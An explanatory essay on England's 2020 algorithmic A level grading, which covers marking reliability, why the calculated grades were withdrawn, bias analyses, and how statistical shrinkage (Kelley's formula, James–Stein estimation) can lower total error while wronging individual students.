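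Averaged over the marks students actually got, the chance of receiving the definitive grade ranged from 96% in a mathematics qualification to 52% in an English language and literature qualification. In every qualification, more than 95% of students would get the definitive grade or one next to it.

The table compares some of these results with Ofqual's test of the 2020 model. Dennis Sherwood read most of the marking figures off a chart in the study, and the geography figure appears in the Sixth Form Colleges Association's *Exam grades can never be accurate but they can be reliable*. The marking figures cover GCSEs and AS levels as well as A levels, so the comparison is approximate.

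| Subject | 2020 model: matches the real 2019 grade | Ordinary marking: matches the definitive grade |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 60.6% | 96% |
| Economics | 64.2% | 74% |
| Geography | 61.9% | 65% |
| History | 67.9% | 56% |

Ofqual found that the model's match rates and those for marking covered similar ranges. But across the 14 subjects in the marking study, the model's match rate at A level ranged only from 56.5% to 67.9%, near the bottom of the range for marking. In mathematics, a student was far more likely to get the wrong grade from the model than from an examiner.

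The two history percentages measure different things, so they do not show that the model was better than an examiner. Suppose an examiner in 2019 gave a history student three marks too many. In Ofqual's test, those marks raised both her grade and her place in the ranking, so the model could still match the grade. In 2020, teachers could not know which students would have had a generous examiner. The model would have matched fewer of the 2019 grades if Ofqual had ranked students by ability rather than by their marks.

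The marking figures also leave out other kinds of luck, such as which questions come up and whether a student is ill on the day. If boards choose test answers that are unusually hard to mark, the figures make marking look less consistent than it is.

### Is one grade in four wrong?

The marking study led to a long argument about what counts as a wrong grade. In January 2019, Sherwood, in *1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong. Does this matter?*, weighted the study's subject figures by the number of candidates and found that about 75% of grades matched the definitive grade. He concluded that about 200,000 of the previous summer's 812,000 A level grades were wrong. The marking study covered only 14 subjects, but they accounted for over 60% of all grades. He calculated that even if every other subject were as reliable as mathematics, about 18% of grades would be wrong.

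Ofqual rejected this reading when the Sunday Times reported it that August. Its *Response to Sunday Times story about A level grades* (2019) denied that the research was about right and wrong grades. It said that many answers, especially essays, have no single correct mark, so "more than one grade could well be a legitimate reflection of a student's performance".

Curnock Cook, a former director at the Qualifications and Curriculum Authority, a government exams body, made a similar case in *How reliable are exam grades?* She argued that the definitive mark is a tool for quality control, and that another expert's mark for the same essay may be just as good. She also said that if Sherwood were right, a sixth form with 200 students each taking three A levels would have 150 wrong grades a year. She would then expect far more challenges, but the exam boards had changed only about 1% of grades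 the year before.

In a comment on her article, Sherwood gave the example of a GCSE English script that could legitimately get 35, 36 or 37 marks. If a grade 4, a standard pass, starts at 36, a student with 35 marks fails and has to resit, though a different marker might have passed the same script.

Ofqual and Curnock Cook are right that a grade is not wrong just because a senior examiner would have given a different one. "One in four is wrong" also makes the study sound more direct than it was, since Rhead and colleagues built their estimates from errors on individual questions rather than having senior examiners re-mark a national sample of whole scripts. But Sherwood's main point still holds, because if two grades are equally legitimate and the choice of examiner decides between them, the result is arbitrary for the student.

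The small number of successful challenges is weak evidence for or against the accuracy of grades, because an exam board changes a mark only if the review finds an error, so a legitimate but unlucky mark stands. Jo Saxton, then Ofqual's chief regulator, told MPs in October 2022 that the small number was a key piece of evidence that grades are right. Sherwood (2022) disputed this in *HEPI Christmas Quiz*.

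The latest figures are in Ofqual's *Reviews of marking and moderation for GCSE, AS and A level* (2025). In summer 2025, schools and colleges challenged 6.8% of AS and A level grades. The boards changed 24.1% of those (1.6% of all grades), nearly always upwards. They also changed 44.3% of the individual paper and coursework marks they reviewed at these levels. Sherwood asked how many errors there must be among the great majority of marks, which nobody reviewed. The error rate there is probably lower, since schools tend to challenge results that look wrong or fall just short of a boundary, but the figures cannot show how much lower.

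In 2026, The Observer's *Nearly 40,000 pupils forced to resit GCSE English* reported new research suggesting that many thousands of pupils could have passed if senior examiners had awarded their grades.

### Does an equal error rate make the model equally defensible?

Even if the model and ordinary marking gave the wrong grade equally often, a student who gets a disappointing grade in an ordinary exam can ask her school to request a review. An examiner can then look at her script and either correct the mark or explain it.

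A reviewer in 2020 could have checked that the exam board had used the right past results, GCSE records and rounding. If they were all correct, the grade would stand, even if the student would have done much better in the chemistry exam. Checking the school's past results would not show how much chemistry she knew. Her rank was the only evidence of her own ability that directly determined her grade, and Ofqual did not allow challenges to it.

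In ordinary exams, boards divide most students' answers among several examiners, so strict and generous marking tend to even out, as Curnock Cook notes. The 2020 model used one prediction to set the number of each grade for the whole class. If that prediction was two As short, two students each lost an A, and the rest of the calculation was unlikely to restore it.

Ordinary exams can still be unfair to some students. A review can correct a mistake, but only the school can request one, and a student whose legitimate mark is just below the boundary has no remedy. Even so, ordinary exams are easier to defend than the 2020 grades at the same error rate, because the reasons for a grade are in the student's own work, where someone can check them.

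### What happened to the teachers' grades

The calculated A level grade matched the teachers' grade for 58.7% of entries, was lower for 39.1% and was higher for 2.2%, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020). There were 718,276 entries, so the model lowered about 281,000 grades and raised about 16,000.

Counting students instead of grades makes the effect look larger. Of the 274,566 students who took at least one A level, 70% had at least one grade changed, and 15% had every grade changed. (The report's text swaps the figures for students who had all their grades changed and those who had none changed, but its tables add up only with the figures given here.) About 177,000 students (65%) had at least one grade lowered and none raised.

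Some students would have missed their predicted grades in a real exam too, so a lowered grade was not necessarily wrong. An unchanged grade could also be wrong if the teachers and the model made the same mistake. The model lowered 39% of grades in 2020 and got 39% wrong in the 2019 test, but the matching figures are a coincidence. It is not known how many of the lowered grades were wrong.

### Little bias between social groups

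Many people suspected that the model had marked down poorer students. Ofqual's analyses found little sign of this on average.

Before choosing the model, Ofqual used the 2019 test to check whether its errors depended on the kinds of students a school had. For five GCSE and three A level subjects, it took the difference between each school's predicted and actual share of students at a grade or better, and fitted a regression:

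Y_i = α + βX_i + γZ_i + e_i

Y_i is the error for school i. X_i describes the school's students by sex, ethnicity, special educational needs, first language, free school meals and local deprivation. Z_i contains the size of the entry and the students' earlier attainment. If β is close to zero, the errors are unrelated to the characteristics in X_i.

Most of the effects were tiny. The largest was in GCSE history, where the model overpredicted the share of grades at 4 or above by 1.6 points for a school with 10 percentage points more white pupils on free school meals. In GCSE English language, the model slightly underpredicted results at schools with more girls, but by more than one point at only about 8% of schools.

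Reducing this kind of bias made the model slightly less accurate. The alternative version, which relied less on a school's history when the school had few past entries, matched slightly more grades in all eight subjects in which Ofqual first compared the models. In A level religious studies, for example, it matched 58.4% of grades, compared with 56.7% for the standard version. But its errors were more closely related to schools' intakes, which was one reason Ofqual preferred the standard version.

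The actual results were also fairly even across the three roughly equal socio-economic groups in Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020). In 2019, the share of grades at A or above was 7.6 percentage points higher in the top group than in the bottom one. In 2020, that gap was 8.4 points in the teachers' grades and 7.3 in the model's. The model lowered the share of grades at C or above by more in the bottom group (10.4 points below the teachers' grades) than in the top group (8.3 points), but the gap was still smaller than in 2019. Ofqual advised caution about such comparisons, partly because research shows that teachers overestimate disadvantaged students more, and partly because students who already do well have less room to gain from generous grading.

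This is good evidence against a large average bias, but grades that are too high cancel out grades that are too low in an average. In A level biology, the model was less accurate for schools with weaker past results. Ofqual did not consider this a disadvantage, because the errors went in both directions. That view is hard to defend to a strong student at one of those schools, who had a greater chance of getting the wrong grade.

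### Who gained from small classes

The exemption for small classes had a clearer effect. The smallest classes kept their teachers' grades, and these classes were much more common in some types of school than in others. The table uses figures from Ofqual's later analysis. Academies are state-funded schools that local authorities do not run.

| Type of school or college | Share of entries in exempt small classes | A or above in those classes | A or above in all classes | Change since 2019, in points |
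|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent schools | 8.3% | 59.7% | 48.7% | +5.4 |
| Academies | 4.4% | 35.2% | 25.4% | +2.3 |
| Further education colleges | 5.9% | 25.5% | 13.8% | +1.5 |
| Sixth-form colleges | 0.6% | 45.4% | 22.0% | +0.2 |

On results day, Ofqual had reported a rise of 4.7 points for independent schools and 0.3 for sixth-form and further education colleges together, using a slightly different set of schools.

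An entry from an independent school was about 14 times as likely to be in an exempt class as one from a sixth-form college. The rule gave an advantage to students in small classes, who were disproportionately at independent schools, although school type was not one of its criteria.

Ofqual attributed the differences between types of school mainly to small classes, but the classes small enough to be fully exempt from the model explain only part of them. If independent school students in those classes had got As at their schools' 2019 rate of 43.3%, the overall share of As at independent schools would have been about 1.4 points lower, which is roughly a quarter of the 5.4-point rise. This is only an estimate, because students in small classes may have differed in ability from those in larger ones. Some of the rest of the rise probably came from slightly larger classes, where the grades were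 a blend of the teachers' and the model's, and some may have come from stronger students.

Ofqual could not have found this advantage in its initial check for bias, because it used grades from the 2019 test, which left out the small-class rules, and looked at students' characteristics rather than the type of school. Its later study of the grades calculated in 2020 found no systematic bias against disadvantaged students or those with legally protected characteristics. That finding is compatible with the advantage for small classes, because students in large classes missed out whatever their background.

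## Why were the 2020 grades withdrawn?

Between 11 and 17 August 2020, the governments of all four UK nations withdrew their calculated grades and gave students the grades their teachers had submitted. The models had done roughly what their designers intended. Ministers dropped the models because so many students disputed their grades at once, and nobody could quickly tell which students were right.

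| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 August | Scotland issues its results |
| 10 August | Nicola Sturgeon, Scotland's first minister, apologises |
| 11 August | Scotland restores the teachers' grades, and the government in England announces appeals based on mock exams |
| 12 August | Wales promises that no A level grade will be below the student's AS grade, usually earned a year earlier |
| 13 August | England, Wales and Northern Ireland issue A level results |
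| 15 August | Ofqual publishes its rules for mock exam appeals and withdraws them the same day |
| 17 August | England, Wales and Northern Ireland switch to teachers' grades |
| 20 August | GCSE results come out on the new basis |
| 25 August | Sally Collier, Ofqual's chief regulator, resigns |

### Scotland

The Scottish Qualifications Authority, which runs Scotland's exams, lowered about 125,000 of the grades teachers had estimated, a quarter of the total. For Highers, the exams Scottish students need for university, its adjustments cut the pass rate by 15.2 percentage points in the most deprived areas and by 6.9 points in the least deprived. Labour's education spokeswoman, Kate Green, cited both figures in a letter to Gavin Williamson the next day and warned him that England was about to do the same thing. The letter is among the emails released to John Dickens of Schools Week.

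Those figures make the Scottish model look more biased than it was. Teachers in deprived areas had estimated results much further above those of earlier years than teachers elsewhere had, so the model lowered their estimates more. Even after the adjustments, the pass rate had risen more since 2019 in those areas than in the least deprived ones. But students whose grades had been lowered compared them with their teachers' estimates, and a higher average for their area was little comfort. When Sturgeon apologised, she acknowledged that students felt they had lost grades because of a statistical model rather than anything they had done.

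Unlike England, Scotland had planned free appeals in which examiners would look at evidence of the student's own work. Ministers backed down before those appeals could be tested. They restored every lowered grade and let the raised ones stand, and the exam authority had to issue 75,000 new certificates. A better appeals process might therefore not have prevented the withdrawal of the English grades, though the lack of one made them much harder to defend.

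### What a student in England could challenge

In his March direction to Ofqual, Williamson had asked for appeals that would check whether the process used the right data and was correctly applied, but would not overturn teachers' judgments (Oldroyd, 2025, *Corporate Statement of Jenny Oldroyd on behalf of the Department for Education*). Under the rules Ofqual settled in May, a school could appeal if the exam board had used incorrect data or made a procedural error. Students could ask their school to check for administrative mistakes, and could complain about bias or discrimination. Ofqual's board refused to let schools appeal on grounds of exceptional circumstances because it thought this would "create more unfairness than fairness", according to Ofqual's (2025) evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry.

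Students had no exam scripts to send back to an examiner, so they had only indirect evidence of their ability, such as mock exams or folders of essays. That evidence did not count under the original rules.

She could sit the exam in the autumn instead. But the A level exams were due to run from 5 to 23 October, with results by Christmas, which was too late for a university place that September.

Ofqual widened the grounds for appeal a week before results day. A school could appeal if it had changed its leadership or governance and its results had improved since. At A level, it needed evidence of improvement over two years. Becoming an academy was not enough by itself. The Department for Education hoped that appeals would help talented students at schools with poor records. In one draft, it wrote that such students "will" particularly benefit. Ofqual asked it to write "might" instead, which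 its lawyers thought really important.

The lawyers had good reason to be careful, because that same day the exam boards told the department that they could not say how many schools were affected until a technical panel had decided what evidence would count. The boards planned to phone schools whose results looked unusual the day before students received them, and they hoped Williamson would describe successful appeals as "rare and exceptional". A week before results day, students with unusual results had been promised a remedy, but nobody had yet decided what they would need to prove.

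### What people had warned about

Officials expected some of this before the government cancelled the exams. On 16 March, according to Oldroyd's statement, they told Williamson that moderating teachers' estimates would probably lower them and "may lead to a high level of challenge". Ofqual had suggested instead a school leaving certificate with the teachers' grades and a short commentary, which it thought might "command more public confidence and be less open to challenge". The final advice to ministers left the certificate out.

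Statisticians objected to the method. In a letter written the day after the A level results, the Royal Statistical Society (2020) repeated concerns that it had been raising since April. It said that teachers' rankings were uncertain, especially in the middle of a class, and that schools' results might not be stable enough for the model to rely on them as heavily as it did. The society had offered Ofqual two of its fellows as advisers. Ofqual would take them only under a confidentiality agreement that, as the society read it, would have stopped them from commenting on the chosen model for some years. The society asked for different terms but got no official answer to its questions, and the fellows never joined.

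Jon Coles, a former senior official in the department, ran United Learning, a large group of schools. On 24 June he wrote to department officials, concerned that outside very small classes, the model ignored teachers' grades and used only their rankings of students. He wrote to Williamson in July and met him on the 15th. Coles told the inquiry in 2025 that he had warned of "serious unfairness" to hundreds of thousands of young people, and that Williamson had replied that Coles might be right but it was too late. The education magazine Tes reported that Williamson did not recall saying so.

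The exam boards had doubts too. At a meeting on 23 July, they worried that the exemption for small classes was making grades more generous in some subjects than in others, and they suggested, among other things, using teachers' grades for every A level. Ofqual rejected the idea the next day, which was the last day it could change anything in time for university admissions. It believed that accepting teachers' grades would undermine public confidence, but less than four weeks later it accepted them for the sake of public confidence.

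On 31 July, Tim Oates of Cambridge Assessment told the department that his team had found between 400 and 4,000 high-performing students whom the model would disadvantage, depending on the version used. He suggested passing their names to universities so that admissions staff could treat them more sensitively. The department and Ofqual decided to leave these students to the appeals process. In *Exam Results 2020*, a Cabinet Office memo written just after the reversal, MacNamara (2020) calls this the wrong decision and argues that many of the faults could have been corrected before results day.

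Correcting the grades was harder than the memo suggests. Whittaker's *Revealed* describes the minutes of Ofqual's board meeting on 4 August, where the board discussed the problem. When a school's teachers gave much higher grades than its record predicted, the students might really have been stronger, or the school might have had too few past results for its record to be reliable. The two causes were "indistinguishable" in the data. The board was "very concerned" that some students would get unreliable results, but "reluctantly" accepted that it had no valid way to fix them in advance.

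In May, when Ofqual first considered how the model would treat strong students at weaker schools, it concluded that it could not help them without creating unfairness elsewhere. Ofqual was right that the data could not settle these cases, but this was also a reason to expect trouble with the appeals, since an appeal based on the same data could not settle them either. Someone would have to look at students' work, and Ofqual could have started planning for that in May.

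Ofqual's board kept its doubts private. On 9 August, its chair, Roger Taylor, called the algorithm "the fairest possible way to recognise students' achievements this year", as Tes later pointed out.

### The week of the reversal

On 11 August, as Scotland restored its teachers' grades, Williamson raised several options with Ofqual, including issuing the teachers' grades in England as well. He preferred to let students swap a calculated grade for a higher mock exam result. Ofqual's board met that evening to discuss the idea, but the department had already sent out a press release, and the media were reporting the new policy while the board was still meeting. The government called the policy a "triple lock" because students could rely on the calculated grade, the mock result or an autumn exam.

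The mock exams gave some evidence of students' own work, but they were inconsistent, since schools set them at different times and in different conditions, and some students had not taken any. The board expected the change to produce "less valid outcomes overall", but agreed to it on 14 August because refusing would damage confidence even more. It also let students without a mock result appeal using coursework, and ruled that no appeal could raise a grade above the one the teachers had submitted.

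The cap made a big difference for some students. The table shows how three students with a calculated C would have fared under the versions that ministers and Ofqual considered that weekend. The third student has neither a mock result nor coursework.

| Mock result | Teachers' grade | Mock appeal with the cap | Mock appeal without the cap | Higher of teachers' and calculated grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
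| A | B | B | A | B |
| C | A | C | C | A |
| None | B | C | C | B |

With the cap, an appeal could never give a student a better grade than the higher of the teachers' grade and the calculated grade. Compared with awarding every student the higher of the two, appeals would only add paperwork and leave some students worse off. Without the cap, an appeal could give students a higher grade than their own teachers thought they deserved.

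The department had known for days how many grades would fall, but on the afternoon of results day Ofqual told officials that it lacked the capacity to analyse results school by school, according to Tes' *Ofqual unable see how grading hit schools*. Sixth-form colleges protested that most of their principals had found problems. MacNamara's memo mentions a report from the Cambridge exam board of a student with a D in maths and an A in further maths, a harder course that students take alongside maths. The model had no rule against that combination because it treated each subject separately.

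Students demonstrated, and some began legal action with the help of campaign groups. The government kept changing the terms of appeals. On 12 August it told schools they would have to pay for unsuccessful appeals (Schools Week, 2020), and two days later it agreed to cover the fees. On Saturday 15 August, Ofqual published eight criteria that a mock exam had to meet, then took its guidance down that evening because Williamson wanted it to reconsider the cap. The same day, Williamson ruled out a U-turn, and the schools minister, Gibb (2020), wrote in *Message to all head teachers and college principals* that he was "confident that the results are fair".

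Ofqual's board met repeatedly on the Sunday. Collier wanted it to switch to teachers' grades and tell Williamson that this was Ofqual's decision. The board instead voted to reissue the appeals guidance without the cap; Collier voted against this. At five o'clock, the board heard that Williamson wanted the cap after all. By then it doubted that the exam boards could handle the appeals in time, even if GCSE results day moved. On Monday, Ofqual and Williamson announced that students would get their teachers' grades, or the calculated grade where it was higher. Wales and Northern Ireland abandoned their calculated grades too.

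Wales withdrew its grades even though most of its students, unlike most in England, had taken AS exams the year before that counted towards their A levels. The Welsh government had already guaranteed that nobody's A level grade would be lower than their AS grade. That rule protected students from the most extreme results and gave them a reason for their grade based on their own exam papers. It did not protect students who had improved since AS level, and it did not stop the protests.

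Collier resigned on 25 August, and the department's most senior official, Jonathan Slater, lost his job soon afterwards. Williamson stayed in office for another year.

### What Ofqual and ministers said afterwards

Taylor apologised to Parliament's Education Committee on 2 September. He told MPs that Ofqual had advised holding socially distanced exams and that Williamson had decided to cancel them. He also acknowledged that the method had failed to win public confidence even where it worked as intended. Students who reasonably hoped for a certain grade would not accept a lower one based on a teacher's ranking and a statistical prediction. This was more serious than admitting a technical fault, because better calculations would not have solved the problem.

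Williamson told journalists that he had become aware of real concerns about the grades over the weekend after results day. This is hard to reconcile with the minutes and emails, which show his department asking about outliers well before then. In his defence, the estimates he had seen put the number of outliers at only a few thousand students, and Ofqual kept reassuring him about the rest. But he had also expressed concern in July about how many grades the model would lower. When the committee asked for the records of meetings between the department and Ofqual, he offered it summaries of two papers and an account of the minutes, on condition that it kept them secret. According to Tes, the committee told him this was not an "acceptable solution".

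Five years later, Williamson told the inquiry more bluntly that the algorithm had been "quite clearly wrong". He blamed groupthink and a failure to understand the algorithm's effect on individuals, Education Business reported in *Williamson says 'many mistakes' made over school closures*.

### Ireland and the International Baccalaureate

Two other exam systems tried different designs that summer, and both had trouble with individual grades.

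Ireland had planned to use schools' past results to adjust teachers' estimates for the Leaving Certificate, its school-leaving exam. After the events in England, the government removed those results from the model shortly before students got their grades in September. The model still compared each class's estimates with the national results of students who had done similarly in the exams taken at about 15. It lowered roughly one grade in six, and the government kept the grades.

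Then the department found mistakes in the code. When combining students' earlier results, the program used their two worst subjects outside the core of Irish, English and maths instead of their two best. The corrections raised grades for about 6,100 students and lowered nobody's. A review of the data and process could fix this kind of error because there was a right answer to check against.

Dropping the schools' records removed one source of arbitrariness but left some students worse off. Freddie Sherry, who had attended Belvedere College, a Dublin school with strong results, argued in the High Court that the change had unfairly lowered his marks. His complaint was the reverse of the one in England, where the model included schools' records, which can hold back an outstanding student at a weak school. A model without those records can lower deserved high marks at a strong school as if its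 teachers had marked generously. The minister had to choose which of these students would bear the risk, and the court ruled against Sherry in *Sherry v Minister for Education* (2021), finding the choice lawful.

The International Baccalaureate, which students take in many countries, issued its grades in July, a month before Scotland. It had more evidence about individuals than Ofqual did, because its own examiners marked students' coursework. It combined those marks with teachers' predictions and earlier students' results at each school. Many students still received grades well below their predictions. In August, Norway's data protection authority announced that it intended to order the organisation to correct its grades. Although examiners had marked some of each student's own work, the authority objected that a grade should not depend on the record of the student's school. The organisation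 revised its results that month, raising some grades and lowering none.

### Were the teachers' grades any better?

Teachers' grades would have put 13.9% of A level entries in England at A*, nearly double the 7.7% in 2019. About 15,000 students who had missed the terms of their first-choice university offer now met them. Durham was among the universities that offered students incentives to wait a year because their courses were full.

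In *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020*, Stratton, Zanin and Noden (2021) compared the teachers' grades with exam grades from 2018 and 2019. They modelled how each year's grades related to students' earlier results and background, their school and the subject, then checked whether these relationships had changed. The 2020 grades were about half a grade higher on average, but the relationships were very similar. Students in the most deprived areas did slightly better than before, and girls gained slightly on boys at A level. Together, the effects of student and school characteristics explained less than 1% of the variation in A level grades.

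This is reassuring about bias between groups, as Ofqual's checks on its own model had been. But like Ofqual, Stratton and colleagues could not measure how many individuals had the wrong result. They also found that earlier attainment predicted teachers' grades slightly better than it had predicted exam grades. Teachers may have filtered out the luck of the exam day, or they may have relied too much on past results and overlooked students who had improved.

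Teachers were also more generous in some subjects than others. Grades rose most in subjects with a lot of coursework, perhaps because teachers based their judgments on coursework marks, which are usually a student's highest. Earlier Ofqual research had found that the ranking of subjects by difficulty changed much more than it normally does from year to year. A student's grade therefore depended partly on which subject they had chosen two years before.

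Schools differed in how generously they graded, which is the best argument for what Ofqual had tried to do. Ofqual's evidence to the inquiry describes a private college whose teachers gave A*s to 73.8% of their chemistry students, when only 34.2% had achieved them over the previous three years. Oldroyd's statement quotes an analysis from July 2020 that found schools submitting only A*s and As, even though their past grades had a normal spread from A* to E. Other schools had checked their grades against past results, as the guidance suggested, and lowered any that looked too high.

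Suppose two students are equally good at chemistry. One school grades generously and gives its student an A, while the other follows the guidance closely and gives its student a B. If both grades stand, the second student may lose a university place to the first because her teachers were careful. Ofqual's defenders could fairly argue that standardisation protected her, as well as students from earlier and later years, who would compete for jobs with people whose grades came more easily. In the public consultation that spring, 89% of respondents agreed with the aims of standardisation, although only 45% of teachers' representative groups did.

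The defenders were right that teachers' grades were unfair between schools, and ministers never solved that problem. Students' results had depended on their school's past results, and now depended on how generously its teachers graded, which students could not control either. But a teacher who had seen a student's work could at least give her a reason for the grade. Most of the errors also favoured students, so fewer people had cause to complain. Someone who lost a place to a student from a more generous school would probably never find out, whereas a student whose grade had fallen from an A to a C knew about it. This helps explain why the public accepted the teachers' grades, but it does not show that they were more accurate.

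Ofqual still thought in December that appeals had been essential for outliers, although the reversal meant nobody used them. In *Further evaluation of summer 2020 awarding* (2020), Ofqual also promised to even out differences in how generously subjects were graded in 2021. The government then cancelled the 2021 exams as well, and teachers decided the grades again, this time without an algorithm. In England, the share of A level grades at A or above reached 44.3%.

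When exams returned in 2022, Ofqual made grading stricter in two steps to avoid a sudden drop in results. That year it aimed for a standard about midway between those of 2019 and 2021, and 35.9% of grades were A or above. In 2023 it returned to roughly the 2019 standard, and the share fell to 26.5%, slightly above the 25.2% of 2019. Students in 2023 needed better work for an A than students in 2021, and sometimes competed with them for the same places. Boomer-Clark (2026) notes in *Why 2026 GCSE results matching pre-pandemic outcomes is impressive* that by August 2026, GCSE results matched those from before the pandemic.

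## Why can group information reduce total error yet wrong individuals?

Using other people's results to judge someone is often good statistics. A test score is partly luck, and the scores of similar people help statisticians estimate how much. They therefore move each person's estimate towards the average of a group, a method called *shrinkage*. This reduces the total error but makes some people's estimates worse.

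### Two students with the same score

In test theory, a student's *true score* is the average they would get if they could take the same kind of test many times without learning anything in between. *Reliability* is the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from differences in true scores rather than from luck. Kelley's formula, which Brennan (2012), in *Regressed Score Estimates and Inconsistencies with Classical Test Theory*, cites from a 1947 textbook, uses reliability to decide how far to trust a score:

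estimated true score = reliability × observed score + (1 − reliability) × group mean

If the reliability is 1, students keep their own scores. If it is 0, everyone gets the group mean.

Suppose the reliability is 0.8 and two students both score 80. The first student's school averages 50, and the second's averages 70. Their estimates are

0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 50 = 74

0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 70 = 78

If the cutoff is 75, only the second student passes. The first student would have needed to score 81.25, while a student at the second school needs 76.25.

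The lower estimate is right on average. An 80 at the first school could come from a student with a true score of 74 who had a good day, or from one with a true score of 86 who had a bad day. The school averages 50, so more of its students have a true score of 74 than 86, which makes good luck the more likely explanation. If true scores and luck are both normally distributed, students who score 80 have true scores that average 74 at the first school and 78 at the second. Estimates calibrated within each school must therefore differ for students with the same score.

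But this is a weak reason to fail the first student. Suppose that scores at each school have a standard deviation of 20 marks. The true scores of students who got 80 at the first school then have an average of 74 and a standard deviation of 8. About 45% of these students deserve to pass, compared with about 65% of those who got 80 at the second school. Because of that difference, the formula fails everyone with an 80 at the first school and passes everyone with an 80 at the second.

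### How much error the formula removes

A standard deviation of 20 means a variance of 400, of which 320 comes from true scores and 80 from luck. The observed scores therefore have a mean squared error of 80. Using Kelley's formula multiplies this error by the reliability, 0.8, which reduces it to 64.

The board could also ignore schools and shrink everyone's score towards one overall average. If the schools are the same size, that average is 60. The reliability in the combined group is 0.84, because the difference between the schools adds to the variation in true scores.

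| Estimate | Mean squared error | First student | Second student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed score | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Shrunk towards the overall average | 67.2 | 76.8 | 76.8 |
| Shrunk towards the school's average | 64 | 74 | 78 |

Most of the reduction in error comes from shrinking everyone towards the same average, which never changes the order of the students. Using each school's average instead removes only another 3.2, but it separates the two students.

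Using the schools' averages reduces error only if they are accurate enough. Suppose the first school has improved and its students now average 70, but the board still uses the old figure of 50. Its estimates for those students are 4 marks lower than they would be with the correct average. This adds 4², or 16, to the mean squared error for that school and brings it back to 80, the same as if the board had used the students' observed scores.

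Even when the averages are right, shrinkage makes the estimates less accurate for some students. A student at the first school with a true score of 80 gets an estimate of 74 on average, which is 6 marks too low. Her expected squared error is 87.2, with 36 from this bias and 51.2 from the remaining luck, compared with 80 for her observed score. At the second school, the same student's expected squared error would be 55.2. With a reliability of 0.8, shrinkage increases the expected error for anyone whose true score is more than 1.5 standard deviations from their school's average, which is about 13% of students in a normal distribution. The weak students among them benefit from the error because their estimates are too high.

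Shrinkage also gives the wrong distribution. The estimates at each school have a standard deviation of 16, while the true scores have one of 17.9, so too few students get very high or very low estimates. If an A required 90 marks, about 13 in every 1,000 students at the first school would deserve one, but only 6 would get one based on the shrunken estimates. Observed scores would give 23 students an A, because luck makes them more spread out than the true scores. The estimates that minimise individual error therefore don't match the true distribution, even when a board knows the reliability and the averages exactly.

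### The debate in test theory

The usual argument for Kelley's formula is that it lowers error, and for some purposes this is a good argument. A university that wants the students with the highest true scores will choose better on average with shrunken scores than with observed ones.

Brennan argues that the lower error has a substantial drawback, because shrunken estimates are biased. Strong students tend to get less than their true scores and weak students more. If one student could repeat the test many times, her observed scores would average out to her true score, but her shrunken scores would not. Kelley's formula is instead right on average across all the students in a group who got the same score. A student who fails cares about the average of her own scores, while an admissions office may reasonably care about the average across students.

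He also objects that a student has one possible estimate for each group she belongs to, and the formula does not determine which group to use. If a board shrank boys' scores towards the boys' average and girls' scores towards the girls' average, the students' ranking would probably change.

Brennan also doubts that the two error figures are comparable, because one covers errors of measurement and the other errors of prediction. This objection is less convincing, since both describe how far an estimate is from the true score, and someone who cares only about total error can compare them. But he is right that a smaller figure doesn't by itself justify using the formula.

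Testing researchers have looked for compromises. In *Penalized Best Linear Prediction of True Test Scores*, Yao, Haberman and Zhang (2019) discuss predicting a student's true score from the student's answers and other data from the test. They accept that this raises a fairness issue if it affects demographic groups differently from a more direct estimate. They add a penalty to make the predictions more consistent across groups, which makes them somewhat less accurate.

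Removing group labels may not be enough. *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021) shows that uncertainty can pull predictions towards different group averages even if the model never uses group membership, if its other data are correlated with membership. A board that hid school names but used data on students' neighbourhoods could still give the two students different estimates.

A better remedy is to collect more evidence about each student. If both students sat a second, equally reliable paper and again scored 80, the reliability of each student's average score would rise to 0.89. Their estimates would be 76.7 and 78.9, so both would pass.

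### Eighteen baseball players

A board has to know the reliability to use Kelley's formula. In 1961, James and Stein published a method that doesn't require it. They proved that when someone estimates three or more averages at once, shrinkage gives a lower expected total squared error than estimating each average separately, whatever the true values are. The proof assumes independent, normally distributed measurements with the same known variance, but the quantities can be unrelated.

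Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, tried the method on baseball. They took the batting averages (hits divided by official attempts) of 18 players after 45 attempts each in the 1970 season, and predicted their averages for the rest of the season. They first rescaled the data so that luck had a variance of about 1. Their version of the estimator is

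estimate for player i = X̄ + (1 − (k − 3)/V) × (X_i − X̄)

where X_i is the player's rescaled average, X̄ is the mean for all the players, k is the number of players and V is the sum of the squared distances from X̄. This is Kelley's formula with the reliability estimated from the data as 1 − (k − 3)/V. If the players differ little more than luck would make them, V is small and the estimates move a long way towards the mean.

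In this case V was about 19, when luck alone would have given about 17. The estimated reliability was only 0.21, so each player's estimate moved 79% of the way to the mean. The total squared error fell from 17.56 to 5.01, and the estimates improved for 15 of the 18 players.

Roberto Clemente was one of the other three. He had hit .400, the method predicted .290, and he hit .346 for the rest of the season. His own record was .054 too high, and the prediction was .056 too low. Efron and Morris had deliberately included him because they knew from other seasons that he was an unusually good hitter, but the formula used only the 45 attempts.

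Clemente's estimate became only slightly worse, but an individual's estimate can become much worse. With 18 players, the expected squared error for one of them can be up to 4.6 times what it would be if the estimate were his own record. James and Stein's guarantee still holds because it covers only the total error, and smaller errors for the other players make up for the larger one.

### Capping the adjustment

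To protect players like Clemente, Efron and Morris used "limited translation" estimators, which still pull each player's estimate toward the group average, but by no more than a set distance from his own record. One version set the limit at 0.68 standard deviations of the chance variation in a player's record, while the ordinary method had moved Clemente's estimate by 1.56.

The cap affected seven of the 18 players, the top four and the bottom three:

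| Player | First 45 attempts | James–Stein | With the cap | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | .400 | .290 | .351 | .346 |
| F. Robinson | .378 | .286 | .329 | .298 |
| Howard | .356 | .281 | .308 | .276 |
| Johnstone | .333 | .277 | .287 | .222 |
| Campaneris | .200 | .249 | .242 | .285 |
| Munson | .178 | .244 | .218 | .316 |
| Alvis | .156 | .239 | .194 | .200 |

In theory, this cap lowers the largest possible expected error for one player from 4.60 to 1.52 times the expected error of using his own record, but it gives up a fifth of the expected reduction in total error. In the actual season, the total error was about 5.8 with the cap and 5.0 without it. A looser cap lowered it to about 4.5, but 18 players are too few to show that a looser cap would usually do better than no cap.

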